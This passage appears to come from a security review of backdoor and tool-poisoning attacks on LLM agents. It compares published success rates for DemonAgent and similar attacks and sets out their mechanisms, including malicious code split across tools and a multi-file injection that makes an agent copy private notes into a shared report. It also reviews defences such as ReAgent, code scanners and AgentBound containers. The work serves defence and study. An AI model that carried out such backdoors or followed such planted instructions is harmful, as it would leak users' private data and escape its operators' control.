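| Web | Not tested | 0% | 0% to 95.40% | 9.44% | 4 |

Feng and colleagues ran six attacks on GPT-5.2, and DemonAgent was the least successful on code and question answering. The other five succeeded in 47.68% to 85.94% of the coding runs. On driving, DemonAgent did better than BadChain and PoisonedRAG.

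Feng and colleagues attribute the high driving rates to feedback. Each altered tool result changes the agent's next action, which changes the situation it then faces, so small errors build up. In coding and question answering, the effect of an altered result often stays within one step.

Gemini 3 Flash reached 95.40% on web tasks, where no other model exceeded 14.35%. On driving tasks, however, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro were both near 11%, while every other model was above 50%. There is no obvious reason for the reversal.

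The benchmark's summary figure for tool attacks overstates DemonAgent's success rate. The benchmark paper's abstract reports "trigger persistence" in 60.28% of tool-stage attacks on GPT models, which is the average attack success rate of AdvAgent and DemonAgent on GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 mini, excluding web tasks. DemonAgent alone averaged 32.9%, while AdvAgent averaged 87.7%.

### Why the rates differ from the original 100%

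Newer models do not explain the gap, because the lowest coding rate, 3.27%, came from a November 2024 version of GPT-4o, which is about as old as the models in the original experiments.

Feng and colleagues probably tested a different mechanism from DemonAgent's. According to their preprint's appendix, the trigger in a tool attack appears in a tool's output or in the environment, and it biases the agent's later planning and decisions. The benchmark replaces only one component of the agent, whereas the original attack also needs code that runs after the final answer. The appendix gives a single design for all tool attacks and does not mention fragments, a lookup table or a check on the order of calls.

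An attack of this kind has to influence the model. The model can ignore a strange tool result, and its safety training may lead it to refuse to delete a database. Neither obstacle applies to the original attack.

The accuracy figures offer some support for this explanation. GPT-5.2 answered 89.37% of questions correctly without an attack and 61.84% under DemonAgent, a drop of 27.5 percentage points. Successful attacks produce wrong answers, but at an ASR of 15.37% they explain at most 15.4 points of the drop, assuming the two sets of questions were comparable. The ported attack therefore seems to disrupt the agent even when the attack fails, while the agents in the original experiments completed nearly all their tasks. This evidence is weak because the other attacks also lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy, to between 47.96% and 64.23%.

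The queries may also matter. If Feng and colleagues used their benchmark's ordinary tasks rather than requests designed by an attacker, the full sequence of tool calls would rarely occur.

*Collaborative Shadows* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows how large this effect can be in teams of agents. DemonAgent's first author and a mostly new group of colleagues published this version of the attack in October 2025. They reported an ASR of 95% to 100% on their two main benchmarks and 51% to 77% on harder tasks, but close to zero without the attacker's altered instruction.

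The low rates in BackdoorAgent are therefore better evidence of how often a misleading tool result changes what a model does, and they do not refute the original result. A company assessing its exposure to DemonAgent should assume that the attack works once the attacker's code and query are in place.

### Models released in 2026

The newest models in BackdoorAgent date from late 2025, and DemonAgent appears to have no published results on any model released in 2026. The closest evidence comes from ClawTrojan, a benchmark of different attacks that are spread over several steps and files. Tan, Dou and colleagues (2026) introduced it in *From Prompt Injection to Persistent Control* and measured an ASR of 95.5% on GPT-5.4.

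In one of their examples, a project note says that release reports need a short diagnostic section. A later settings file defines that section as text copied from a file of private notes. When the user asks for the report, the agent may copy private text into a shared document.

Tan and colleagues also ran two older benchmarks of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. These attacks almost never succeeded against GPT-5.4. The model seems to have become good at recognising a malicious instruction when it appears in one place, but not when it is split into harmless-looking pieces.

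DemonAgent depends even less on deceiving the model, because its fragments never reach the model as instructions. A 2026 model would probably still trigger it, perhaps more reliably than an older one, since newer models are better at carrying out long requests.

### Defences that check the model's behaviour

*Your Agent Can Defend Itself against Backdoor Attacks* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2025) presents ReAgent, a defence for agents whose model has a backdoor trained into it. ReAgent uses the agent's own model to look for inconsistencies. At each step, it checks whether the agent's action fits its thought. At the end of the task, it reconstructs the user's request from the thoughts alone and compares it with the real request.

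Suppose a backdoor makes the agent delete files. Either the agent's thoughts will omit the deletion and not match the action, or they will mention it and the reconstructed request will contain something the user never asked for.

Li and colleagues tested ReAgent on operating-system, database and shopping tasks, using three models and two kinds of backdoor. Between 2% and 48% of attacks still succeeded undetected, and ReAgent wrongly flagged 3% to 24% of harmless runs. It did best on database tasks. For one database backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo, ReAgent cut the ASR to 4%, while the two alternatives tested on that model left the ASR above 90%. On GPT-4o, which they tested only on operating-system tasks, the ASR was 12% and the false-alarm rate was 6%.

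ReAgent would probably miss DemonAgent, although nobody seems to have tested this. In an attacked run, the agent's thoughts match its actions, and the request ReAgent reconstructs would match the real one because the attacker's query does ask for those tool calls. The unrequested timestamps are inconsistent with the thoughts, but a tool adds them, and ReAgent checks only the actions the model chooses.

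Other defences did worse even against backdoors in the model itself. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors through training data, base models that already contained one, and the environments in which developers collect training examples. A small number of poisoned examples made an agent leak confidential user information with over 80% success. Four guardrail models, which screen for unsafe behaviour, and one defence based on the model's weights failed to detect or prevent the leaks.

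A check of the weights would not detect DemonAgent. Guardrail models could at least read the timestamps, but a guardrail that misses an actual leak seems unlikely to flag an entry that gives the time.

Feng and colleagues tried a detector based on the probabilities a model assigns to the words it writes. The detector did only modestly better than guessing across tasks and attack types. It should do no better against the original DemonAgent, because that attack's harm never passes through the model's output.

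### Scanning the tools' code

A scan of source code can cover both the tampered tools and the code that joins the fragments. In *MalTool*, Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026) measured how well six existing scanners find malicious tools. They generated 1,300 stand-alone malicious tools and hid malicious functions in 5,727 real tools, covering 13 kinds of harm.

One of the 13 closely resembles the harm in the DemonAgent experiments. The tool saves the user's prompt and the record of the agent's run in a local file for the attacker to collect later. The table gives the miss rates for this harm. The false-alarm rates cover 1,147 code repositories of real tools presumed harmless, and combine Hu and colleagues' figures for 11 categories.

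| Scanner | Missed, stand-alone tools | Missed, hidden in real tools | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Bandit | 78% | 23.6% | 63% |
| Semgrep | 100% | 63.3% | 17% |
| Tencent A.I.G | 72% | 72.8% | 38% |
| Cisco MCP Scanner | 99% | 9.5% | 0.6% |
| AntGroup MCPScan | 87% | 68.9% | 36% |
| All six combined | 67% | 4.3% | 66% |

Using all six together catches nearly every hidden function but also flags two thirds of the harmless repositories, a false alarm rate that few companies could work with.

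Cisco's scanner looks much better on hidden functions, but it missed almost all the stand-alone tools that do the same harm. Hu and colleagues suggest that malicious code can stand out more when ordinary code surrounds it. They also point to high false-alarm rates, which make a scanner more likely to flag any altered tool. That cannot explain Cisco's result, because its scanner raised hardly any false alarms.

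These figures probably overstate how well scanners would detect the version of DemonAgent that is split across tools, because each malicious tool in the test contained a complete harmful function.

DemonAgent's joining code should be easier to find, because it dynamically executes the assembled program and Hu and colleagues gave Semgrep extra rules for code that is obfuscated or that runs other code dynamically. A company would have to scan the agent program as well as its tools to catch the joining code this way. Nobody seems to have measured how often such rules would catch it.

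### Isolation and access limits

Access limits work even when nobody has recognised the malicious code. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) runs each MCP server, a program that supplies tools to an agent, in its own container. The server can access only the files and network addresses on an approved list.

One test of AgentBound used a server that tried to steal a private key. Without restrictions, the server sent the key out. With the network blocked, it could read the key but not send it, and under the full restrictions it could not read the key at all. AgentBound also stopped two servers that secretly switched to a different web address. The containers added a few tenths of a second to server startup and, on average, less than a millisecond to each later operation.

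AgentBound cannot stop an attack that stays within a server's permissions. It would probably not have stopped postmark-mcp, since an email tool needs permission to send email. Many servers also need broad permissions. Bühler and colleagues found that, of 296 popular servers, 83.1% needed outgoing network access and 49.3% needed to write files.

Containers would probably stop only part of DemonAgent. They should keep tampered tools from planting the joining code, but AgentBound leaves the agent program outside the containers. If the joining code is already in the agent program, the assembled program also runs there, unaffected by the limits on the tools.

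Running each tool in a separate process offers less protection than running it in a container. *My Credentials, Please* (2026), a study of file leaks through MCP servers, notes that local servers typically have the same file permissions as the user. A separate process can therefore reach the user's files unless sandbox rules prevent it.

*Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) recommends giving every server a list of approved network addresses and a file system that is read-only by default, with write access only to named folders. It provides no measurements to support this advice. Applying the same limits to the agent program should block both the file write in the DemonAgent experiments and the transfer to a malicious website that the file write represented. A banking agent needs to contact only a few servers, so its list of approved addresses could be short.

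The hidden program could still misuse a folder or an address that the agent legitimately needs. But researchers could easily test the basic protection by rerunning the original experiments with the agent program confined to a few approved folders and counting how often the hidden program still writes its file.
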